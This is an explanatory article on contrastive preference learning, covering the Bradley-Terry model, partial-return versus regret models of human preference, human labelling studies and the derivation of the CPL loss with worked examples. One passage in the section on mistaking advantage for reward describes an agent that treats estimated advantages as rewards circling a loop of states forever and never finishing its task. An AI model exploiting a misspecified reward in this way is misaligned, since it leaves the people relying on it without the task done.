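# Contrastive preference learning: its regret-based loss, its optimality assumption, and its failures on weak or noisy data

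## Learning a policy from recorded comparisons

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) trains a controller, such as the program that moves a robot arm, from people's judgements about which of two short recordings shows better behaviour. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) as a single supervised loss that needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. They said it could learn from any stored data, including recordings of poor behaviour. Cho, Ju and colleagues dispute this in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025). They argue that the loss implicitly assumes an optimal controller made every recording, and that learning suffers when the recordings come from controllers of mixed skill.

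### States, rewards and values

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on simulated tasks, including one in which a robot arm has to open a drawer. At each time step the arm is in a state $s$, which might list the positions of the gripper and the handle. The controller picks an action $a$, a small movement of the gripper, and a new state follows, perhaps partly by chance. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe this setup in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

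A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each step. Suppose the reward is 1 at the step when the drawer opens, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step. The return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps from now. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, opening the drawer 20 steps from now gives a return of $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82, and opening it 60 steps from now gives about 0.55. Reinforcement learning uses trial and reward to search for a policy with the highest expected return.

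Two value functions keep track of how well things are going. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the policy $\pi$ picks every action from then on. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the next action is $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have picked, and $\pi$ takes over afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Suppose the gripper is on the handle and a mediocre policy would open the drawer in 20 steps. After a sideways jerk pulls the gripper off the handle, the same policy needs 60 steps. The advantage of the jerk is 0.55 − 0.82 = −0.27.

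That figure depends on which policy acts after the jerk. An optimal policy $\pi^*$ might open the drawer in 10 steps from the handle and in 30 after the jerk. The optimal advantage $A^*$ of the same movement from the same state is then 0.74 − 0.90 = −0.16, a smaller penalty because the optimal policy recovers sooner. CPL uses $A^*$, and much of the argument about the method concerns whether $A^*$ is the right measure for data from the mediocre policy.

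The labeller sees the recordings in segments. A segment, $\sigma = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_k, a_k)$, is a run of consecutive states and actions, 64 steps long in the drawer experiments. The behaviour policy is the policy that was in control during the recording. It could be a partly trained network or a person with a joystick, and the people who later train on the data may not know which.

### From scores to preferences

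For many tasks, nobody can write down a good reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings. People can still recognise a well-scrambled egg, even if they couldn't control the robot well enough to make one. So a labeller watches two segments and picks one. We write $\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-$ when the labeller prefers $\sigma^+$.

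To learn from such answers, a method needs a rule that connects them to numbers. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, a logistic formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If the segments have scores $S_1$ and $S_2$, then

$$P[\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2] = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}.$$

Options with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players estimates the probability that one beats the other. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the probability.

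The formula allows for mistakes, mostly between segments of similar quality. Christiano and colleagues thought human labellers also make mistakes when one segment is clearly better, so in their own system they assumed a fixed 10% chance that an answer was random.

The formula does not define the score, which is usually the partial return, the discounted sum of the rewards inside the segment. CPL instead uses regret, which measures how far the segment falls short of optimal behaviour.

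### A reward model first, then reinforcement learning

CPL aims to replace a two-phase method that Christiano and colleagues gave its modern form. Their labellers compared video clips one or two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to answer. In the first phase, a neural network $\hat r$ assigns a reward to each step, and a clip's score is the sum of its rewards. Training minimises $-\log P[\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-]$, summed over the comparisons, to make the Bradley-Terry probabilities match the labellers' answers. The second phase treats $\hat r$ as the true reward and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on it. In their system the two phases ran side by side, so the improving policy kept supplying new clips to compare. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the tasks they tried.

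Existing methods for stored data still typically learn a reward or preference model and then run reinforcement learning, according to Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*.

Fitting the reward is supervised learning and fairly easy, and most of the difficulty comes afterwards. If the drawer opens at step 200, the algorithm has to work out which of the 200 movements helped open it. Policy-gradient methods do this by running the policy, adding up the rewards that followed each action, and making an action more likely when the total was high. The total depends on everything that happened later in the run, including luck, so it varies widely between runs and the algorithm needs many of them to average out the variation. PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, used 3.84 million extra steps of live interaction when Hejna and colleagues tried it on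 their robot tasks.

Other algorithms learn the value functions using the recursion that $Q(s,a)$ should equal the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. The next state's value is itself an estimate, so these algorithms train each estimate on a target computed from another estimate, which is called bootstrapping. An error in the estimate at step 199 carries into the target for step 198, and then into the target for step 197.

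In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with a toy combination lock, a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They trained one Q-learning agent that bootstraps at every step and another that bootstraps only every 64 steps, then lengthened the lock from 256 states to 4,096. As the lock grew, performance dropped faster for the agent that bootstrapped at every step.

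More data was not enough on harder problems. Park and colleagues gave four standard methods up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount, on four long simulated robot tasks. All four methods failed completely on the hardest task, which was to pick and place eight cubes. One of them was a form of imitation that does no bootstrapping. CPL also avoids bootstrapping because it doesn't use reinforcement learning. This can be an advantage, but bootstrapping is only one of the reasons long tasks are hard.

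### What "offline" rules out

In its original form, CPL is an offline method, meaning that the dataset is complete before training begins and the learner does not act until training is over. Levine and colleagues distinguish this from "off-policy" learning, a broader term for any method that can use data from a policy other than the one being trained. Many off-policy methods collect more data as they learn.

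Suppose every recording in the drawer dataset shows the arm gripping the handle from above. An online learner could try gripping from below and find out within a few seconds whether that works better. An offline learner can only extrapolate from the recordings, and it may never find the good behaviour if none of them comes close to it.

Extrapolation also tends to overestimate values. A Q-learning algorithm builds its targets from the action with the highest estimated value. Estimates for out-of-distribution actions, which the dataset does not contain for that state, are little better than guesses, and taking the maximum selects the guesses that are too high. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, give this overestimation as the reason most offline methods keep the policy close to the data or lower the estimated values of unseen actions.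 Trying the bad grip once would correct its estimate, but an offline algorithm cannot try actions.

The states shift as well as the actions. A slightly different policy takes the arm to slightly different places, where what it learned from the recordings may no longer hold. Levine and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bound on pure imitation. If a policy copies optimal actions and errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the recorded states, the best guarantee on its expected number of mistakes over a task of $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner may also collect correct actions for the states it reaches itself, the guarantee improves to $H\epsilon$. For a 200-step drawer task and an error rate of one in a thousand, those terms are 40 and 0.2. The first is a worst case, in which one slip puts the gripper somewhere no recording covers and makes further slips likely. The bound does not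 apply directly to CPL, which does more than imitate, but CPL trains only on recorded states, so it has no special protection against this drift.

### Rewarding randomness

Ordinary reinforcement learning has no use for randomness once it has found the best action. If gripping the handle from above and from below work equally well, a policy that always grips from above is as good as one that tosses a coin. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning breaks the tie in favour of the coin. It adds a bonus for unpredictability to the reward at every step:

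$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\right].$$

The term $-\log \pi(a_t|s_t)$ is large when the chosen action had a low probability under the policy, and its average over the policy's actions is the policy's entropy in that state. The bonus for the choice of grip is zero if the policy always grips from above, and averages $0.69\alpha$ if it picks each of the two grips half the time.

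The temperature $\alpha$ sets how much the bonus for randomness counts relative to reward. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the bonus disappears and the ordinary objective returns, while at a very high temperature the optimal policy acts almost at random. In between, the optimal policy chooses better actions more often but still sometimes chooses slightly worse ones. For example, if the grip from above is a little more reliable, the policy uses it more often and still grips from below some of the time.

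The value functions also account for entropy. Cho and colleagues define the value of a state as the average of $Q^\pi$ over the actions that the policy might pick there, plus $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy in that state. $V^\pi$ therefore includes the entropy bonus for the current choice, while $Q^\pi$ includes only the bonuses for later ones. In the theory of CPL, $\pi^*$, $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $A^*$ always refer to this version of the problem. CPL uses this objective because it ties the optimal advantage of an action to the probability that the optimal policy gives it. This lets CPL train a policy without first learning a reward or value function.

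### Two methods for comparison

The experiments compare CPL mainly with two other methods that use the same data. The simpler one builds on behaviour cloning, which imitates the recordings by raising the policy's probability of taking the recorded action in each recorded state. A policy cloned from the drawer recordings copies the jerks along with the clean pulls.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the labels to improve on this. In Hejna and colleagues' version, the policy first clones all the segments, then continues on only the preferred ones. It doesn't train on the rejected segments again, so it never learns to avoid what they show. SFT can also copy failures, because a preferred segment only has to be judged better than the one it was compared with. If the arm misses the handle in both segments, SFT still clones the preferred one.

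Preference-based implicit Q-learning, or P-IQL, is a two-phase method. It fits a reward model to the comparisons and then runs implicit Q-learning, the algorithm of Kostrikov and colleagues, which they designed so that training never asks for the value of an action outside the dataset. The algorithm learns three functions:

- The state value $V$ comes from a lopsided squared error. At the setting that Hejna and colleagues used, a recorded action whose $Q$ lies above the current $V$ pulls with weight 0.7, and one below it pulls with weight 0.3. $V$ therefore settles above the average of the recorded actions, some way towards the best of them.
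- $Q$ comes from the recursion, with the reward plus $\gamma V$ of the next state as its target. An ordinary squared error averages over the chance in what happens next, so one lucky transition does not make a poor action look good.
- The policy is a weighted clone. Each recorded action counts in proportion to $\exp(\beta(Q - V))$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours the better moves.

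P-IQL has to learn four functions, including the reward model, while CPL learns one. When Hejna and colleagues trained both from camera images for 200,000 steps on a single graphics card, P-IQL had 9.6 million parameters and took 16.5 hours, while CPL had 2.1 million and took 10.2 hours.

P-IQL fits its reward on the assumption that labellers judge by partial return, but the labels in the drawer experiments follow regret. Hejna and colleagues show that this mismatch need not hurt P-IQL, because the reward fitted to regret labels approximates $A^*$, and a policy that is optimal for $A^*$ is also optimal for the original reward. They even expected regret labels to help P-IQL, since $A^*$ gives a value for every movement of the arm, while the original reward may give no signal until the drawer opens.

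## Regret as a model of what people prefer

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a gap between two scores into a probability, and it works with any score. If labellers judge by partial return, the score of a segment is

$$S_{\text{return}}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

If they judge by regret, it is

$$S_{\text{regret}}(\sigma) = -\sum_{t=1}^{k} \gamma^t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

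The bracketed term is the expected return lost by taking an action instead of acting optimally from the same state. Regret is the discounted sum of these losses, and the minus sign gives the segment with less regret a higher score.

The two scores differ when reward arrives only at the goal, a case that Hejna and colleagues use to motivate CPL. Suppose two five-step segments both begin 20 steps from opening a drawer. In one, the gripper moves straight towards the handle and ends 15 steps away. In the other, it drifts off and ends 25 steps away. The drawer stays shut in both, so both partial returns are zero and the formula gives each segment an even chance of being preferred. The direct approach has no regret because every movement was the best available. The drift delays the earliest possible opening from step 20 to step 30, so its regret is 0.82 − 0.74 = 0.08.

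A gap of 0.08 gives only a 52% chance that the labeller prefers the better segment. If opening the drawer earned a reward of 50 instead of 1, the gap would be about 3.9 and the chance 98%. Setting the scale of the rewards therefore also sets an assumption about how consistent the labeller is.

The regret model comes from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They also describe a case where partial return and regret rank two examples of driving in opposite orders. One car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The car about to crash has the higher partial return, since only the scrape has been penalized so far. The car that escapes has the lower regret, and most people would presumably prefer its driving.

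The models agree when the environment is deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this case by simulating labels on whole trajectories, because partial-return labels on short segments don't match human judgement. But a learner then has to work out which part of a long trajectory led to the preference.

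### From lost value to optimal advantages

Knox and colleagues begin with tasks in which each action has only one possible result. Without discounting, they define the regret of a segment as

$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_1) - \left(\sum_{t=1}^{k} r_t + V^*(s_{k+1})\right),$$

where $s_{k+1}$ is the state after the last action. This is the return available at the start, minus the rewards collected, minus the return still available at the end. Suppose every step costs 1 and the goal is five steps away. Two steps in the wrong direction collect −2 and leave the goal seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Two steps in the right direction also collect −2, but their regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0.

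The formula is a sum of losses over single steps, each equal to $V^*(s_t) - [r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})]$. The value of every state in the middle of the segment is added once and subtracted once, so the only state values left are those at the start and end.

This definition fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that pays 11 or −10 with equal probability, after which the task ends. The gamble is the optimal choice because it is worth 0.5 on average. Yet if the gamble loses, its $\text{regret}_d$ is 10.5, compared with only 0.5 for the safe action, even though the gamble was the better decision.

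To remove the luck, Knox and colleagues add a correction to each step, equal to what actually followed minus what the action was worth on average:

$$V^*(s_t) - [r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})] + [r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})] - Q^*(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t) = -A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

The actual outcome cancels, so the regret of each step is its negated optimal advantage, and the regret of a segment is the sum of these over its steps. The gamble now has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses, and the safe action still has a regret of 0.5. CPL uses this corrected version, with discounting and values that include the entropy bonus.

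Regret under this definition does not depend on the behaviour policy. Two recordings with the same states and actions have the same regret, even if an expert made one and a random program made the other. The sideways jerk in the earlier drawer example adds 0.16 to the regret, whichever policy made it. Cho and colleagues use a rival definition in which regret does depend on the behaviour policy.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

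To see which score describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Workers steered a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50, and either one ended the run. Each move cost 1, or 2 on brick, and some cells also held a coin worth 1 or a roadblock that cost 1. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars.

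The workers learned the rules by driving the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. Knox and colleagues discarded the answers of 58 workers who did badly on a comprehension quiz and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The other 50 workers gave 1,812 preferences.

Since the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate both scores for every segment. They measured each model's fit by the average of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigned to the worker's answer. Lower is better, and assigning 50% every time gives 0.693. Partial return scored 0.620 and regret 0.573, about the same as always assigning the worker's answer a probability of 54% and 56%, respectively. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Knox and colleagues deliberately chose many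 pairs on which the models' predictions differ, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary data.

A more flexible model shows how people's preferences differ from the regret model. It gives separate weights to the value of the start state, the rewards collected and the value of the end state. Partial return corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret to −1, 1 and 1. With the reward weight scaled to 1, the best fit to the workers' answers was −0.53, 1 and 0.94, with a loss of 0.548. People gave the end state's value almost as much weight as the regret model does, but they gave the start state's value only about half as much. They therefore rated segments that start in a good position more favorably than the regret model does.

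The van always moved as commanded, so the two definitions of regret are equal in this task. The experiment supports the idea that people's preferences depend on more than the rewards in the segment, but it can't show whether people also ignore luck, as the corrected definition requires.

### What unlimited labels could reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked which kind of label would be more useful if people gave it reliably. They assumed a labeller who follows one preference model exactly and provides infinitely many labels, covering every possible pair of segments of a given length. The model is identifiable if any reward function and discount factor that best fit those labels lead to the same optimal policies as the true ones.

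The regret model is provably identifiable. A segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the top-ranked segments are exactly the optimal ones. Because the data include every segment, the top-ranked ones identify the optimal actions in every state. The proof holds for noisy or noiseless labels, provided that the segment with lower regret is preferred more than half the time.

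Partial return can fail this test even with unlimited data. In the gambling example, a labeller who never makes mistakes prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing. This ranking stays the same if winning gives a reward of 9 instead of 11, even though gambling is then a bad choice. Random labelling errors can help, because their frequency indicates how far apart the rewards are.

Even noisy labels based on partial return can't always identify the optimal policy when a task can end early. Adding a constant to every reward raises the scores of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the labels stay the same. But if each step towards a goal has a reward of -1, adding 2 makes it +1, and the optimal policy then never reaches the goal. The discount factor may also change which policy is optimal, but labels on one-step segments can't reveal it because it doesn't affect their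 partial return.

The problem with early endings showed up in the delivery task. On the first batch of human labels, the rewards learned with partial return led to worse driving than random moves. To help the partial return model, Knox and colleagues then collected comparisons in which one segment ended sooner than the other. With these included, both models always led to near-optimal driving given about 180 or more comparisons. With roughly 18 to 90, the regret model succeeded more often.

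Results with simulated labels were similar. In 100 randomly generated delivery grids, each model learned from labels that followed its own assumptions. With ten comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in 66 grids and the partial-return model in 52. With 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91. The proof requires labels on every possible segment, which no stored dataset of robot movements can contain.

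### Mistaking advantage for reward

Many systems fit a reward model on the assumption that people judge by partial return. If people instead judge by regret, their labels depend on sums of optimal advantages, so the fitted reward approximates $A^*$, as it does in P-IQL. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the consequences of this mismatch.

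Using the exact $A^*$ as the reward preserves the optimal policy because the best action in each state has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative one. The highest total reward from any state is therefore zero, so an agent can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest immediate reward. This also makes learning easier, and in simulations Q-learning needed less experience with the advantage as its reward than with the original reward.

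An estimate of $A^*$ can cause more problems when used as a reward. The labels can't be used to identify an added constant here either, so the best action in a state may not have an estimated advantage of zero. If the estimates around some loop of states add up to a positive number, an agent that treats them as rewards can circle forever and never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task even when it should continue.

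Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs. They compared treating the estimated advantage as a reward with taking the action that had the highest estimate. Performance differed in 75 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of them. In the other two, both approaches were near-optimal. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of a task brought the highest estimate in each state closer to zero, but not to zero.

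This analysis adds a condition to the argument that P-IQL can cope with regret labels. The optimal policy is preserved if the fitted reward's maximum is zero in every state, but ordinary reward fitting doesn't enforce that.

Developers fine-tuned chatbots such as ChatGPT by learning a score for each reply and then training the model to produce high-scoring replies as though the conversation ended after each one, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a reply affects the rest of the conversation. Under the regret model, the score can instead be read as an optimal advantage, which already accounts for what follows, so picking the highest-scoring reply is correct for any discount factor.

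### Teaching people to follow a model

If people don't quite follow the preference model an algorithm assumes, one option is to change how they label. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, again mostly with the delivery van. They showed some people each segment's partial return or regret during labelling, and trained others to calculate one of the two scores, with practice and feedback. In another experiment they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", while the others asked about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making".

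The table shows how often people chose the segment with the better score. The first figure in each pair is for the control group, and the second is for people the researchers tried to steer towards that score.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Display the score | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train, then label the same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
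| Train, then label a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the scores had a large effect, but it requires the true reward function, which nobody has in practice. Training people is more realistic, and it raised agreement with partial return by 22 percentage points and agreement with regret, which started higher, by 7. When people trained on the van game and then labelled a spaceship game, only the partial return training carried over. Changing the question raised agreement with partial return by about 10 points and had no significant effect on agreement with regret.

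Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game was tiring. In the spaceship experiment, people trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return, and rated themselves worse at working out their score (4.6 against 6.0 on a seven-point scale). They still agreed more with the rule they had learned (6.6 against 4.8), so people seem to find regret a sensible standard even though it is hard work to calculate.

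The unsteered control groups are the best evidence that regret-like judgement comes naturally. In the training and question experiments, their choices matched regret 69% to 73% of the time and partial return 54% to 60%. However, both segments in each of those comparisons began in the same state, so the start values cancelled out and people never had to allow for them, which workers in the 2022 study did only partly. In the experiment that displayed scores, most pairs had different starting points and many were chosen to tell the models apart, and the control group matched regret only 56% of the time. These results show that people look ahead, but they are weaker evidence that people judge fully by regret.

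The evidence on luck is even weaker. In a final experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. The control group's choices matched the definition of regret that counts luck 67.8% of the time and the corrected definition, which leaves luck out, 65.9% of the time. Asking about better decision-making lowered agreement with the corrected definition to 61.2%, although the change was not significant with ten people per group. The experiment gives no evidence that people naturally ignore lucky outcomes, which CPL assumes they do when a task involves chance.

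### Can a labeller know what is optimal?

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object in *SP3O* that a labeller may not know the optimal policy, and so can't meaningfully estimate regret. Their alternative adds the rewards in a segment to a rough estimate of how well the policy shown will do afterwards. This sum is also higher for the gripper that approaches the handle than for the one that drifts away, but the labeller only has to extrapolate from the behaviour they are watching.

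Others replace the optimal values with the labeller's own expectations. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people judge by "bootstrapped return", which depends on their beliefs about future rewards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* uses the same model, and the 2025 paper writes the score as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V_*(s_T),$$

where $V_*(s_T)$ stands for the rewards that the person anticipates after the last state. A labeller with mistaken beliefs can fit this model perfectly and still rank segments differently from true regret.

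Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can tell optimal segments from suboptimal ones, and they expect this to be less true where people have less expertise. They compare the assumption to a common one in imitation learning, that human demonstrations are optimal or nearly so. A labeller doesn't need to know exact values, only to sense which segment fell further short of optimal, and the Bradley-Terry formula allows for mistakes when the two segments have similar regret.

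The delivery grid was a fair test of this reply, because Knox and colleagues designed it so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out from most cells. Regret still predicted people's choices better than partial return did. But these people knew the rewards and had driven the van, and the researchers had removed anyone who seemed not to understand the task. Someone labelling clips of an unfamiliar robot may have a much poorer idea of what the best controller could do. Human judgements of simulated locomotion, discussed below in connection with noisy labels, are closer to the robot case.

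The delivery experiments also don't show whether people expect the driver to act optimally after a segment or to carry on as before. Knox and colleagues built their main set of segments by listing every possible run of three moves, so the workers had no skilled or clumsy driver to recognise. A labeller who has spent an hour watching the same clumsy robot arm might expect it to stay clumsy. That labeller would count the sideways jerk as a loss of 0.27, whereas CPL assumes 0.16.

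## From optimal advantage to a supervised loss

CPL starts from a labeller who follows the regret model. The score of a segment is then the discounted sum of its optimal advantages, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$S^*(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t), \qquad P[\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S^*(\sigma^+) - S^*(\sigma^-))}}.$$

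The labels therefore carry information about $A^*$, which ranks the actions in every state. The next step is to learn a policy from the labels.

### Why not fit the advantage function?

The obvious way to learn the optimal advantage is to train a network as in reward modelling. The network assigns a number $A_\theta(s,a)$ to each step, and training adjusts the network until the formula matches the labels. Knox and colleagues did this in their gridworlds and then took the action with the highest estimated advantage. Hejna and colleagues call this the naive approach, because an advantage function has to satisfy a condition that the preference loss does not enforce.

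The condition comes from the definition of $V^*$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action in every state must have an advantage of zero. With the entropy bonus, the corresponding rule is

$$\sum_a e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha} = 1 \quad \text{in every state } s.$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the network gives the three actions in some state the values 0, −1 and −2. Their exponentials are 1.00, 0.37 and 0.14, which add up to 1.50 rather than 1, so these values are not the optimal advantages for any reward. Subtracting log 1.50, or 0.41, from each value would make the exponentials add up to 1. Without this correction, every segment gets an extra 0.41 for passing through the state, regardless of the action taken there. The network can then fit a preference label by raising the values of the states in a segment instead of learning which actions were good.

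The correction is easy to compute with three actions. But a robot arm has a continuous range of movements, so the sum becomes an integral over all of them, which training would have to compute at every state in every segment. Hejna and colleagues consider this intractable for large networks.

### The advantage as a log-probability

A policy satisfies a condition of this form because its probabilities add up to one in every state. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the two conditions are the same. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) state this as a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, and Hejna and colleagues credit it to earlier work by Brian Ziebart.

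The proof takes a few lines. $Q^*(s,a)$ already assumes optimal behaviour after the current action, so the only open choice is the set of probabilities $\pi(\cdot|s)$ for the current one. The best choice maximises the average of $Q^*$ plus the entropy bonus:

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\big(Q^*(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s)\big).$$

Let $Z(s) = \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$ and $p(a|s) = e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}/Z(s)$. Then $Q^*(s,a) = \alpha \log p(a|s) + \alpha \log Z(s)$, and the expression becomes

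$$\alpha \log Z(s) - \alpha \sum_a \pi(a|s) \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{p(a|s)}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi$ from $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The optimal policy is therefore $p$, and the value of the state is $V^*(s) = \alpha \log Z(s)$. Putting these together gives $\pi^*(a|s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\alpha}$, or

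$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s).$$

For example, let $\alpha = 0.1$, and suppose that gripping the drawer handle from above is worth 1.0 and gripping from below is worth 0.9. The optimal policy grips from above 73% of the time and from below 27%. The value of the state is 1.031, more than either grip is worth, because it includes the bonus for choosing between them at random. The advantages are −0.031 and −0.131, which are also 0.1 times the logarithms of 0.73 and 0.27.

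In the delivery van study, an optimal action had no regret, but under this version of regret even the best grip has some. When a state has two equally good grips, each has an advantage of $-0.69\alpha$, while a state's only sensible grip has an advantage near zero. A segment can therefore score lower for passing through states with several good options, although nobody would call that a mistake. The effect is small when $\alpha$ is small compared with the differences in value that matter.

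The identity holds exactly only for an optimal policy and its true values. Hejna and colleagues trained an expert network on each of four robot tasks and compared segments using several scores that should be equivalent. Two of these scores, $\alpha \log \pi$ and $Q - V$, agreed on only 70% to 73% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The derivation is still valid, but trained networks can be far from satisfying the identity.

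### The loss

Substituting the identity into the preference model removes the advantage function. The score of a segment under a policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, is

$$S_\theta(\sigma) = \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{k} \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t),$$

and the CPL loss is the average of $-\log P$ over the labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(\sigma^+,\sigma^-)}\left[-\log \frac{e^{S_\theta(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S_\theta(\sigma^+)} + e^{S_\theta(\sigma^-)}}\right].$$

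The loss contains no reward, $Q$ or $V$. Computing it means summing the log-probabilities that the current policy assigns to the recorded actions in each segment, then comparing the two sums. This requires neither running the policy nor bootstrapping. The main drawback is its memory use, because scoring a segment requires all its steps at once. In the robot experiments without images, one batch held 96 pairs of 64-step segments, or 12,288 states.

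The score measures only how likely the policy is to take each recorded action in the state where it was recorded. It leaves out the chance of each new state following from the last, which the probability of the whole recording would include. A lucky transition therefore adds nothing to the score, as the luck-corrected definition of regret requires.

The temperature $\alpha$ controls how strongly a preference separates the policy's probabilities for two actions. Suppose a labeller compares one-step segments from the same state and prefers one action 90% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, the policy matches these labels by making that action 9 times as likely as the other. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it has to make the action $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely.

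### One pair by hand

Set $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and take two segments of two steps each. The policy gives the preferred segment's actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the rejected segment's actions 0.4 and 0.5. Exponentiating a sum of logarithms gives a product, so the preferred segment counts for 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the rejected one for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Hence

$$P[\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-] = \frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.20} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad -\log \frac{2}{3} = 0.405.$$

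The policy already ranks the preferred segment higher, but not by much. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the same probabilities would give a preference probability of 52% and a loss of 0.659.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The loss falls at a rate of $\alpha\gamma^t(1-P)$ as the log-probability of an action in the preferred segment rises, and at the same rate as the log-probability of an action in the rejected segment drops. The factor $1-P$ makes the gradient larger for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. In this example the rate is 1/3 for all four actions. It would be 0.8 if the policy had ranked the segments the wrong way round, with $P = 0.2$, and only 0.05 at $P = 0.95$.

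To see the effect of one step, suppose that the four actions occur in four different states with two possible actions each. The policy is a table that stores an adjustable number for every action and turns these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. A gradient step of size 1 then gives:

| Action | Probability before | Pressure on log-probability | Probability after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Preferred segment, step 1 | 0.80 | +1/3 | 0.82 |
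| Preferred segment, step 2 | 0.50 | +1/3 | 0.58 |
| Rejected segment, step 1 | 0.40 | −1/3 | 0.31 |
| Rejected segment, step 2 | 0.50 | −1/3 | 0.42 |

The preference probability rises to 79% and the loss falls to 0.239. The probabilities of the two actions in each state sum to 1, so lowering the probabilities of the rejected actions also raises those of two actions that appear in neither segment.

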